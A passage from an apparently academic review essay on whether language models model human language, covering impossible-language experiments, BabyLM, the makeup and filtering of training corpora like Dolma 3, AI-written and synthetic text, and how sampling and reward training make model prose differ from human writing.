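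Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, see a repetition of the 1960s, when psychologists tried to predict the difficulty of a sentence from the number of grammatical transformations in its derivation. That theory failed as a general account, although some of its findings have lasted. Nair and Phillips accept that language models give much better estimates of which words are hard. What they want is an account of how people process those words, step by step. They favour models based on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain keeps predicting its input and corrects itself by the errors. They report that one such model predicts reading data about as well as a language model of similar size. (Nair and Resnik are among its authors.)

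Futrell and Mahowald agree that a match at the computational level doesn't establish a match at the algorithmic one. On present evidence, a language model is useful for measuring how predictable a word is, but it is a poor model of what readers do when a prediction fails.

### Impossible languages

If neural networks learn as people do, they should have trouble with languages that people can't learn. Many linguists believe that grammatical rules always refer to phrases and never to a count of words. No known language, for example, makes a sentence negative by putting "not" after the third word. In 2003, Musso, Moro and colleagues taught people both real grammatical rules and made-up ones that counted words, and found that a brain network including Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the two.

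Moro and two colleagues claimed in 2023 that the distinction between possible and impossible languages cannot be formulated for a language model. Chomsky and others wrote the same year that such models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this by altering every sentence of an English corpus according to a rule. In some versions they shuffled the tokens at random. In others they used a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, put all the even-numbered tokens before the odd-numbered ones, or reversed all or part of the sentence. In another, a marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural came four words after the verb instead of immediately after it. They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch five times on each version and measured its perplexity on 10,000 new sentences altered in the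 same way. The network learnt English more efficiently than these impossible languages.

The size of the difference varies a great deal. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the test with GPT-2 and with much larger networks. The figures show how much higher each network's perplexity was on the altered text than on a matching control:

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
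|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Even tokens, then odd | 30% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| Part of sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 5.5% | 3% |
| Whole sentence reversed | 1% | −0.5% | not reported | not reported |

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object that the hardest of Kallini and colleagues' languages was the random shuffle, and that the network learnt several of the others almost as easily as English. They are right about the random shuffle. No learner can predict an order that a random number generator chose, so even a perfect model would have a higher perplexity on the shuffled language. This increase comes from the higher entropy of the source, so it is not evidence about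 the learner.

The fixed shuffles are better evidence. Each maps English sentences one-to-one onto shuffled sentences, so a perfect model would have the same perplexity on both. GPT-2's gap of 58% must come from GPT-2 and how Jia and colleagues trained it. Futrell and Mahowald attribute such gaps to inductive biases, a learner's preferences among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. One bias they mention, which suits human languages but isn't specific to them, favours languages in which words that help predict each other are close together.

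Kallini and colleagues' counting languages have a different weakness. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the control isn't based on phrases either, because a marker that comes right after the verb also follows a counting rule, with a count of zero. The experiment may therefore show that a network prefers short distances to long ones, but the dispute was about phrases versus counting.

Attempts to repeat the result in other languages have had mixed success. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv et al., 2025) found that the real language was easier than its impossible variant in only 28 of 54 cases, about what chance would produce. *Anything Goes?* (2025), a study of 12 languages from four families, found that GPT-2 could mostly distinguish a real language from its own impossible variants, but not all the real languages were easier for it than all the impossible ones.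 The second test is hard to pass because perplexity also depends on how the tokens divide each language.

Even the result for reversed text varies between studies. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a GPT-2 loss of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version, a far bigger gap than Jia and colleagues found. But this experiment had only one training run for each language.

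Jia and colleagues conclude that larger networks rely less on grammar and more on meaning, and so can master impossible languages. But their large networks had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and needed only some further training on the altered sentences. Similarly, an English speaker can learn to read backwards in an afternoon, but that doesn't show that a baby could learn backward English as a first language. Size does seem to make some difference, since the Qwen networks all had the same amount of earlier training, but the gap for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% up to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion.

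So the claim that networks learn possible and impossible languages equally well is false, at least for GPT-2 and English. But nobody has found a network with the sharp boundary between the two that Moro and his colleagues believe exists in people.

Futrell and Mahowald now doubt that people have such a boundary. They point out that Musso's subjects learnt the impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real rules. This is a problem for Moro, who has to rely on the brain scans instead. It is less of a problem for Bolhuis and colleagues' claim that children can't acquire rules based on word order alone, because Musso's subjects already had a first language. Testing that claim directly would be unethical, because it would mean raising a child on shuffled English.

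### A child's quantity of text

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, while commercial models train on thousands, and often hundreds of thousands, of times as many. Futrell and Mahowald concede that these models don't learn as children do. But the gap might reflect how companies build models rather than how much data a network needs.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests this by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, the best models of the first round came close to Llama 2, a Meta model trained on some two trillion tokens, on tests of grammar and language understanding. Many of them did so by going through the same text hundreds or thousands of times. A model that goes through 100 million words a thousand times processes 100 billion words in training, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

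The winner of the 2024 round, out of 31 entries, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. The organisers found that entries using more computation generally did better. None of the entries that learnt from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, although pictures should help if the problem with text is that it leaves out the world. For 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the data.

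The BabyLM corpus also differs somewhat from what a child hears. It includes transcripts of adults talking to children, but also film subtitles, telephone conversations, old books and Wikipedia articles in simple English. These results are good evidence that a network can learn a lot of grammar from 100 million words, but much weaker evidence that it learns the way a child does.

### How possibly and how actually

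Suzuki and Sugawara propose judging the value of such experiments by distinguishing a how-possibly explanation, which shows how something could come about, from a how-actually explanation, which identifies what really brings it about. Their example of a how-possibly explanation is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of counter on a grid and let each move if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. The counters ended up segregated even when the threshold was only about a third. This showed that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, contrary to what many people had assumed, but it didn't show why any real city is segregated.

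Some linguists say that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with knowledge specific to language. If a network without such knowledge learns the grammar from similar material, it is a counterexample to this claim, even if it hardly resembles a child. The network is then a model of a possible learner.

A how-actually explanation has to meet higher standards. The model must take the same kind of input as people and predict their behaviour across a wide range of cases, and its inner workings must correspond to the brain's at some suitable level of abstraction. Suzuki and Sugawara think that today's models meet neither requirement, given the quantity of text they need, the reading-time results and the dispute over brain recordings. They place models on a continuum between the two kinds of explanation and think that BabyLM moves them towards the how-actually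 end.

The continuum is a little misleading. A locksmith might show that a burglar could have opened a door with a hairpin. Using a hairpin more like the suspect's makes the story more plausible, but somebody still has to examine the lock to find out what happened.

*The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition*, a 2023 manuscript, describes BabyBERTa, a small network from 2021 whose developers trained it ten times over on 5 million words of speech to children. They thought this roughly equivalent to the language experience of a six-year-old. BabyBERTa did well on agreement between words and on which objects a verb can take. It did much worse on words such as "any", which is fine in "She didn't buy any bread" but not in "She bought any bread", and on the limits to what a question can ask about. It was also less accurate than most two-year-olds at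 forming questions.

A language model's success with agreement shows that a network can learn agreement from the amount and kind of text it was trained on, without anyone programming in the rule. This is evidence against the claim that such learning is impossible, but weaker evidence against the general idea that learners need a bias towards language. Chemla and Nefdt (2024) point out in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* that engineers have tried enormous numbers of network designs and kept the ones that did well, mostly on language. The networks may owe their success to biases built in by this selection, much as evolution may have built biases into us.

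The network's failure to learn how to use "any" doesn't show that children are born knowing how. Another network might learn it from the same words, and children can also learn from tone of voice, gestures and seeing what people are talking about.

BabyBERTa's success also does not show that children learn agreement the way it did. It learnt by filling in missing words using the rest of the sentence, both before and after the gap, whereas a listener has to wait for the end. Its transcripts were already divided into words, but a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound. Children also use language to ask for things, which BabyBERTa never did.

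To learn something about children, researchers would have to compare the network's mistakes with children's mistakes. Bolhuis and colleagues point out that children go through stages of using constructions that the adults around them don't use. A network that went through the same stages in the same order would be far more interesting than one that only got the same final score. Researchers can also control a network's training text in ways they can't control what a child hears, for example by removing every question that begins with "can". If the network then had trouble with questions in general, they could predict that children who seldom hear such questions would too, and look for those children to test the prediction.

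## What documented training corpora contain

The organisers of BabyLM choose text to resemble what a person hears, but developers of larger models choose it because it is plentiful and because models trained on it do well on tests. Many people nevertheless call the result a model of "human language". A few developers publish their corpora, so we can check how well that description fits.

This section's main example is Dolma 3, the corpus that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for Olmo 3. Ai2 has also released newer data. Its *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, announces five fully open models, but the largest has 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the largest Olmo 3 model. Dolma 3 is therefore a better guide to how developers train a large model.

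### The sources of Dolma 3

*Olmo 3* gives the following figures for pretraining:

| Source | Tokens collected | Tokens used | Mixture weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers with typeset formulas | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% |
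| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |
| Languages other than English | filtered out | only what the filters missed | close to 0% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

The tokens used include repeats. On average, the model was trained on the code three times and the mathematics pages four and a half times, but on only about half as many web tokens as the developers had collected. Mathematics pages and papers with formulas add up to 3.5%, and the PDFs and ordinary web pages also contain some mathematics.

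To set the proportions, the developers trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to test questions. They used the results to estimate how any other mixture would do, then picked the one with the best predicted average, subject to a limit on repeated text. The chosen mixture has far more text about science, mathematics and software than the web does. As with GPT-3, the developers did not choose the proportions to match what people write or read.

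The institute's earlier corpora were quite different. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the first was 83.5% web pages, 13.8% code, 2.5% reference works and 0.2% books. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that over 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining text came from the web and about 2% was code. The share of code fell from 14% to 2% and then rose to 7% in about two years, although English changed very little in that time. Dolma 3 has no separate source of books, though some books must be among its PDFs and web pages.

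### Corpora with other rules of entry

Some developers select text by its copyright status. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents 8 terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or openly licensed. By comparison, Dolma 3's web pages alone came to 36.5 terabytes after its developers removed duplicates. Selecting by licence also changes whose writing is included, because governments and encyclopedias often publish under open licences, while people rarely attach a licence to a forum comment.

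*Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese corpus with three sources: part of a large web collection, a collection of Brazilian legal and legislative documents, and the Portuguese Wikipedia. The developers chose these sources so that they could trace where all the text came from. The corpus has about 20 billion tokens, roughly 1/300 of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3.

Other corpora are built around a choice of languages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) documents each source in a corpus of about 27 trillion tokens, in which the developers raised the share of German. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus drew on FineWeb-2, a multilingual web corpus. *Apertus* (2025) lists a companion study on the effects of respecting website owners' requests to keep their text out of training.

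All these corpora contain human language, but very different parts of it, such as Brazilian statutes and English-language forums for Python programmers.

### How filters change what is included

Dolma 3's web pages come from 104 snapshots that Common Crawl took between 2013 and the end of 2024. The snapshots hold 252.6 billion pages, many of them captured repeatedly. Only 3.15 billion different pages, about one in 80, contributed to pretraining.

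The developers first filtered pages using simple rules about their addresses and text. They removed 0.9% of the pages because the address was on a blocklist or contained a banned word or part of a word. Banning parts of words can remove harmless pages. For example, a ban on "sex" would also remove the University of Essex's website. Rules about length removed another 40% of the pages, rules about symbols 22%, and rules about repetition within a page 12.5%. The developers also deleted lines with stock phrases such as "items in cart", and dropped any pages left empty.

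**Language identification.** A small program then estimated how likely each page was to be in English, and the developers kept pages that scored at least 0.65. This removed only 2.4% of the original pages, although *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 37% of crawlable pages with a reasonable amount of text contain no English. The earlier rules had probably already removed most non-English pages. For instance, a rule that counts words by the spaces between them finds hardly any words on a page of Chinese.

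A threshold of 0.65 may also remove pages by people who write in English, such as those who switch between English and Tagalog within a paragraph or spell a dialect as it sounds. The published count of removed pages doesn't show who wrote them.

**Removal of duplicates.** These rules left 38.7 billion pages, two thirds of which were exact copies of others. The developers kept one copy of each. They then looked for near-copies by cutting each page into short sequences of tokens and comparing the sets. They treated two pages as the same if the pages shared about 80% of all the sequences that occurred in either, and kept the one with the latest crawl date. Finally, they deleted most repeats of long passages that recurred across pages. This left 9.7 billion pages.

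A "true distribution" of English leaves open, among other things, whether a repeated text counts once or every time it appears. Removing duplicates makes it count once, so a press release that 200 newspapers print word for word has the same weight as an unread blog post.

**"Quality" classifiers.** The developers next sorted the pages into 24 topics and scored each page with a program they had trained on examples of good and ordinary text. The ordinary examples were a sample of web pages. The good examples came from four collections. One contains answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and the others are largely chatbot text, including a large set of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. A page therefore scores well if it looks more like a helpful answer than like an ordinary web page.

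Within each topic, the developers threw away the 40% of pages with the lowest scores and repeated the top 5% up to seven times. Small models trained on the result predicted the answers to test questions better than models trained on an unrepeated or evenly repeated selection. But the method favours people who explain things to strangers in complete sentences, and they are a small minority of the people who write.

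One developer's classifier can also shape other developers' models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose web text comes from two published corpora, each already filtered by its own quality classifier. One, DCLM-Baseline, also supplied the web pages for OLMo 2. OPEN-1B's developers relied on these filters, and their main addition was a stricter cut-off for the other corpus, which kept only the quarter that scored highest for educational value.

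C4, a corpus made from a single Common Crawl snapshot, excludes pages that contain words on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the text this filter removed and found that it was disproportionately from or about minority individuals.

A blocklist matches words regardless of what the writer means, so it catches sexual health advice for gay men along with pornography. It also catches words that are insults in one community and friendly in another.

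Filters applied one after another compound the effect. Suppose 5% of the collected text is in some dialect, and a filter removes 40% of that text but only 5% of everything else. The dialect's share falls to

0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 3.2%

After three filters like this one, it is down to 1.3%, so a group of writers can almost vanish even when no single filter is very unfair.

### Duplicates, odd sources and test questions

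Dodge and colleagues also found unexpected text in C4. Large amounts came from patents and US military websites, and some was the output of translation programs or examples from the benchmarks researchers use to test models. Two years later, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reported sixteen analyses of ten corpora, including C4. It found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a popular open corpus, were duplicates. Several of the corpora contained personal information, machine-generated text, or questions from well-known tests such as the Winograd Schema Challenge.

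Developers now deal with duplicates much more thoroughly, as Dolma 3 shows, but not in every corpus. OPEN-1B's developers did not compare its two web sources with each other, so near-copies remain. Dolma 3 also contains plenty of repetition that its developers added on purpose.

Developers still find odd sources when they look in new places. Olmo 3's developers collected 238 million PDFs, starting from academic websites. Because some of these files might be private, they used language models to sort them by type and look for personal details. They then judged whether each type of document is meant for the public, so they would keep a conference paper that gives its author's name and employer but remove a bank statement with the same details. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs that remained after earlier steps.

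Training data also still contains test questions. Olmo 3's developers searched the data for midtraining, the 100-billion-token stage after pretraining, and found whole sets of test questions, mostly in collections that others had published. One collection contained over 60,000 training examples from a single reading test. The developers removed the matches they found and compared models trained with and without them.

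Contamination had raised the scores considerably on some tests. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked in full, the model did better without the leaked questions. The developers suggest that the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. They searched mainly the later stages of training, because models seem to memorise most near the end. The web pages used in pretraining may therefore still contain test questions.

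### AI-written text on the web

In 2021, machine-made text was a minor concern in web corpora. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%) contained text that a language model had written or edited.

They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken since January 2019, leaving out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Open Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, scored all the pages, and Binoculars, another detector, scored those with some English. Both make many mistakes. To measure false alarms, they assumed that pages from before 2022 contain practically no AI text. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of these older pages that were only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. To measure misses, they used collections of text known to be AI-written. Open Pangram caught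 72% of the text in a large English collection but only 36% of the text in other languages.

In simplified form, the correction works like this. Let p be the true share of AI pages, s the share of AI pages that the detector catches and f the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. The share it flags altogether is ps + (1 − p)f, so

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If Open Pangram flags 27% of English pages, the true share is (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or one third. The actual model also lets the error rates vary with a page's language, length and type of site, and carries the uncertainty in those rates into the result.

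The corrected share is 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. The second figure is much less certain because the available test texts come from models of about 2023 and cover few languages. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages the test texts don't include. The researchers regard the 36% detection rate as a minimum, and if the detector catches more than that, 17% is too high.

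AI text is also unevenly spread. It appears on about 30% of .com pages but only 6% of government and university pages, and most of the growth comes from small sites that few others link to. Anyone collecting web text for a model could therefore avoid much of it by keeping to well-known sites, but would lose the hairdressers, rabbit breeders and local clubs whose pages make up most of the web.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, seems to contradict these figures. It ran the detector Open Pangram on nearly half a million English pages, also from Common Crawl, and only 10% were flagged in July 2026. The study did not correct for the detector's errors, but this explains only part of the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, far fewer than in the other study, so it was apparently set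 more strictly or given cleaner text. If the true share were a third, the detector would have to be catching under 30% of AI pages to flag only 10% overall.

That is possible, particularly if many of the rest have had only light editing. A tenth is probably too low anyway, since a detector tuned for few false alarms misses a lot.

Both studies count old pages together with new ones. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT came out. The Pew Research Center's notes on method cite a separate study by Dolezal and colleagues, based on the Internet Archive, that found AI text on 35% of newly published websites.

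Neither study gives a figure for machine translation. Visokay and colleagues' method would leave much of it out, because translation programs were already producing a lot of web text before 2022, and the correction treats all text from before that year as human-written.

### Synthetic text made for training

Developers also produce synthetic text deliberately, often because they have run out of good pages. They usually have one model rewrite existing text to train another. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia's developers used Qwen3, a Chinese model, to rephrase good but not top-quality web pages with five different prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. They also had pages in nine languages translated into English.

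The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) may describe the largest documented effort to generate training text. A data company generated over 8 trillion tokens for the model, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The developers drew the model's 17 trillion training tokens from a mixture of 20 trillion. If all the generated text went into that mixture, it made up about 40% of it.

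Some developers save most of their synthetic data for late in training. In *EngGPT2* (2026), Nvidia's collections of synthetic instructions, mathematics and code account for none of the first stage, 13% of the second and 41% of the third, or about 14% overall. Olmo 3's pretraining text contains no deliberately synthetic material, but 58% of its midtraining tokens come from sources that the developers label as synthetic. These include rewritten mathematics pages, quiz questions based on Reddit discussions, and other models' step-by-step reasoning.

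Olmo 3 reports separate tests of many of these sources. The developers typically continued training a model on 10 billion tokens, half from the new source and half from the web, and compared the result with that of training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The quiz questions raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 55.6 to 58.8, but lowered the score on school mathematics from 22.4 to 21.2. In a smaller test, synthetic reasoning raised the school mathematics score from 18.4 to 26.8 and lowered the MMLU score from 55.2 to 53.7. Four of Nvidia's five synthetic collections did worse than good web pages, and the developers left them out.

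So synthetic text mainly helps with the kind of task it imitates. But these experiments measured exam scores, which could improve even as a model gets worse at predicting what people write.

One reason to expect this is a process that researchers call model collapse. Suppose an expression occurs once in every million words that people write, and a model has learnt this rate exactly. If the model writes a million words, there is a 37% chance that the expression won't appear. If it is missing, a second model trained only on those words would have no evidence that the expression exists and could never restore it. Over several generations of models, common words and opinions replace rare ones.

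The argument depends on the word "only", because the expression comes back if the second model also sees a large amount of human writing. Olmo 3's developers kept ordinary web pages and PDFs in midtraining so that the text would not differ too much from the pretraining text. But human writing on the web is getting harder to separate from model-written text. Visokay and colleagues expect that future models may write less like people and more like earlier models if the web keeps changing this way.

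### What is largely missing

Most of the language that people produce is conversation, but no source in Dolma 3 is a collection of conversations. The web has some interviews, subtitles and transcripts, but most of these are edited or scripted. This leaves out a great deal of language. If a child hears up to 100 million words by the age of 13, then 45,000 thirteen-year-olds, as many as live in one large city, have together heard about as many words as Dolma 3's web text has tokens.

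Private writing is missing because crawlers don't reach emails, text messages or medical notes, and developers try to remove any that have leaked onto the web. Ai2's PDF crawler also doesn't bypass paywalls or crawl websites that disallow it. The remaining text is mostly writing that people were willing to show to anybody, and people write differently when they know that anybody might read it. The length rules cut this down further, because two-line replies are very common but make poor web pages.

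Many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little or no written text online, and even widely spoken ones have far less than English. Ai2's *How researchers adapted Dolma for better Thai language models* describes a carefully filtered Thai corpus of 47 billion tokens, about 1% the size of the web text used for Olmo 3. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model built mainly for Tamil and trained on 68 datasets, some machine-translated and some written by another model. The model's Tamil therefore partly reflects how translation software writes the language.

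### Human language, code and machine text

Using the developers' own labels, we can sort Olmo 3's training text as follows:

| | Pretraining (5.93 trillion tokens) | Midtraining (100 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly human language | 93% | 32% |
| Human, but not natural language: code | 7% | 10% |
| Not written by humans: deliberately synthetic | none | 58% |

Because midtraining is so short, synthetic text makes up only about 1% of the total. "Human language" is therefore a roughly accurate description of the pretraining data, but "public English writing, mostly from the web, with some code" would be much more informative to a user.

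The categories in the table are not cleanly separated. Code contains comments and documentation in ordinary English. The PDFs contain tables and formulas, and the developers removed a file for this reason only if tables made up more than 30% of it or numbers more than 20%. Some of the synthetic text is very close to human writing. One collection consists of existing test questions fitted into templates. A rephrased web page keeps its author's facts and perhaps much of the argument, but the words, which are what a language model learns to predict, come from the rewriting model.

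The human category also contains unlabelled AI text. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that about 16% of English-only pages contained some AI text by January 2025, just after Olmo 3's last snapshot. Most of the snapshots are much older, so the share in the whole corpus is probably a few percent. It could be higher, because the quality classifier was trained partly on chatbot output as examples of good writing, and may have given chatbot-written pages some of the highest scores.

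## How model output differs from human language

A network trained only on human writing might still produce text that no person would write. Post-training changes the probabilities the network learnt, and a sampling procedure then picks tokens according to them. Anyone who says a system "models human language" therefore has to look at its output as well as its corpus.

The claim could mean at least four things about the output:

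- It is well formed, meaning that it follows the rules of the language and makes sense from one sentence to the next.
- Readers cannot tell it from text that people wrote.
- It has the same statistical profile as human text, so that words and constructions occur at the same rates.
- It has the same range as human text, so that the model's texts differ from one another as much as texts by different writers do.

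Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) begin *Do LLMs write like humans?* by calling language models "capable of writing grammatical text", which is a claim about form. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the psychologist Cameron Jones, who ran a series of Turing tests, says it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans", which is a claim about readers. Resnik writes that the "primary, definitional goal" of a language model is to approximate the distribution of human text. This goal concerns the text's statistical profile, and Resnik is not saying that models have achieved it.

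Well-formed text can still be recognizable as machine-produced, as a bank's automated letters are. A model can also match the average of human writing without matching the variation among writers. Suppose half of a group of writers never use semicolons and the other half use four on every page. A model that uses two on every page matches the group's average, but nobody in the group uses semicolons at that rate.

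Resnik's goal requires more than matching averages. A model that gave every possible text the right probability would also match the range of human writing, and readers could only guess whether a text came from the model or a person. Nobody knows those probabilities, so researchers count particular features instead. A model can match people on those features and still differ on others.

The claim about form is the least disputed, at least for recent models writing English, though there are odd exceptions among base models. In Reinhart and colleagues' experiment, a small base version of Meta's Llama 3 used the name Deborah 308 times in one document. Every sentence in such a document may be grammatical, so good form must include more than grammar.

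### How a program chooses tokens

At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so they add up to one.

If a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the program uses these figures unchanged at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it squares them, which gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and divides each result by their sum, 0.38. The new probabilities are about 66%, 24% and 11%, which add up to 101% because of rounding. At temperature 0 the program always picks the first word.

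The effect builds up over a text. At temperature 1, the chance of avoiding the most probable word at five such choices in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At temperature 0.5, it is about 0.5%. Text that reads like the work of a writer who regularly prefers the less obvious word is therefore uncommon at temperature 1 and very rare at 0.5.

Many programs also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to reach a total of p. With p at 0.9, a common choice, this usually rules out a word that people use once in a thousand times in a given context.

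Sampling settings such as temperature seem to have little effect on style, so they probably don't explain why chatbots sound alike. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) had 16 models continue the first 500 words of texts from a collection of contemporary British English. It scored the continuations on six dimensions of style that Douglas Biber worked out from grammatical features that tend to occur together, such as the past tense and "he" or "she" in stories. A model's scores at temperature 0 were usually close to its scores at temperature 1. One exception was a version of GPT-3.5 that continues text instead of chatting, which did very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at 0.

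These scores measure grammatical habits. Temperature could still affect which ideas a model comes up with, as Milička and his co-authors point out.

### What rewards do to probabilities

In much post-training, a program gives each response a number, the reward, and adjusts the network so that responses with high rewards become more probable. The reward may come from a second network that has learnt to predict people's ratings, or from a check of the answer. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the old model. The training then tries to maximise

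average reward − β × D(new‖old)

where D is the divergence of the new distribution from the old one, measured here with natural logarithms, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The distribution that maximises this gives each response y the probability

new(y) = old(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this distribution "best" and use the formula to replace the reward in the quantity being maximised. It becomes β log Z − β × D(new‖best). The first term is fixed, and a divergence is never negative, so the highest possible value comes when the new distribution is identical to the best one.

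For example, a base model might answer questions with a polite summary followed by a list 10% of the time. The reward is 1 for this style and 0 for every other, and β is 0.25. The exponential of 1/0.25 is about 54.6, so the style's weight rises from 0.1 to 5.46, while the other styles keep their combined weight of 0.9. The style's probability rises to 5.46/(5.46 + 0.9), or about 86%. With β at 1, it would rise only to about 23%.

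The other styles lose share even though nobody penalised them. If there were nine, each starting at 10%, each would fall to about 1.6%. So the preference that changes the model's average style also narrows its range. This can happen without any rater wanting it, since the raters may only share a liking for polite lists.

Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, and the rewards are often poor estimates of what anyone prefers, so the formula shows the direction of the change better than its size. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) describe an experiment that fits the formula well. They trained a small Qwen assistant to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, rewarding correct sentences and penalising long ones. Most of the sentences had a shorter and a longer version, such as without and with an optional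 "that". People use both, and are more likely to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict.

When Clark and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the old model, any length penalty made the network choose the shorter version almost every time. When they included that penalty with a weight of β = 0.04, the network's preference for the shorter version rose more gradually as they increased the length penalty. With neither penalty, how often the network chose the shorter version varied between training runs, from never to always, because the reward favored neither version.

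The network also started to drop "that" after "sure" and "so", although neither construction had occurred in the training. But of the four unrelated constructions the researchers tested, only the possessive shifted, and only in the runs without the penalty for moving away from the old model.

When the reward depends only on whether an answer in mathematics or code is correct, a correct solution gets the same reward whether its English is clear or tangled. Clark and colleagues suspect that this training, together with limits on the length of text a model can work with, pushes models towards dense prose. Human raters are a less likely source of the pressure because they tend to prefer longer answers. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a small model's prose denser, but not that this happened in the large commercial models.

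### Grammar and vocabulary

People write differently in a court judgment than in a film script, so Reinhart and colleagues used matched texts to compare models with humans. They took 12,000 English texts from six genres, including academic articles, fiction and transcripts of speech, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models and asked each for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. Then they compared each model's output with the second human passage, using 66 of Biber's features. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained.

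OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human writers. An example is "leaning on his agility" in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often, and passives that don't name who did the action about half as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and nearly a quarter of its texts contained "tapestry".

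Many of these words are fine in a novel, but the model also used them where a journalist or scientist wouldn't. Its apparent preference for certain words is therefore partly a failure to match its vocabulary to the genre.

Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. But the base versions of Llama 3 were much closer than the versions Meta had trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the main cause of the difference is post-training rather than the corpus or network size.

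Milička and colleagues found much the same with other models and another collection of texts. Because people's style also varies within a text, they measured how much the second half of each human text differed in style from the first. The largest Llama 3.1 base model's continuations differed from the human ones by about the same amount. Most assistants shifted the style further, usually towards conveying information and away from involvement with the reader. Instruction training changed GPT-3.5's fiction a lot but its news and academic writing little. Given a passage about what it means to hope for something, GPT-4.5 wrote of a "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" that was "brave, grounding, life-giving".

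The results for Czech were much worse. The best model there, Claude 3 Opus, was about as far from human style as the worst models were in English. Llama, which had been the best in English, produced no usable Czech, and some other models repeated one sentence or paragraph endlessly at temperature 0. So a model may not even produce well-formed text in a language that makes up a small share of its training data.

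Models also change writing that they only edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that, compared with essays people wrote alone, essays written with a model had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. People revising a text usually changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. Most of the lost pronouns seem to have disappeared along with personal experience. The models turned essays that argued from the writer's own experience into impersonal essays about the issue.

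### Differences that persist in newer models

OpenAI and Meta have replaced most of the models in these studies, and models may be using "tapestry" less often. The best evidence on newer models comes from Clark and colleagues, who studied nine models, including four from Anthropic's Claude 5 series and three versions of GPT-5.6. They looked for features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading.

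All nine models used more word pairs that never occur in comparable human text, and more often gave a thing a verb that normally needs a person or an animal, as in "Puzzle patterns where this asymmetry bites". In conversation, most of them strung more nouns together ("a horror movie soundtrack generator") and placed words that belong together farther apart.
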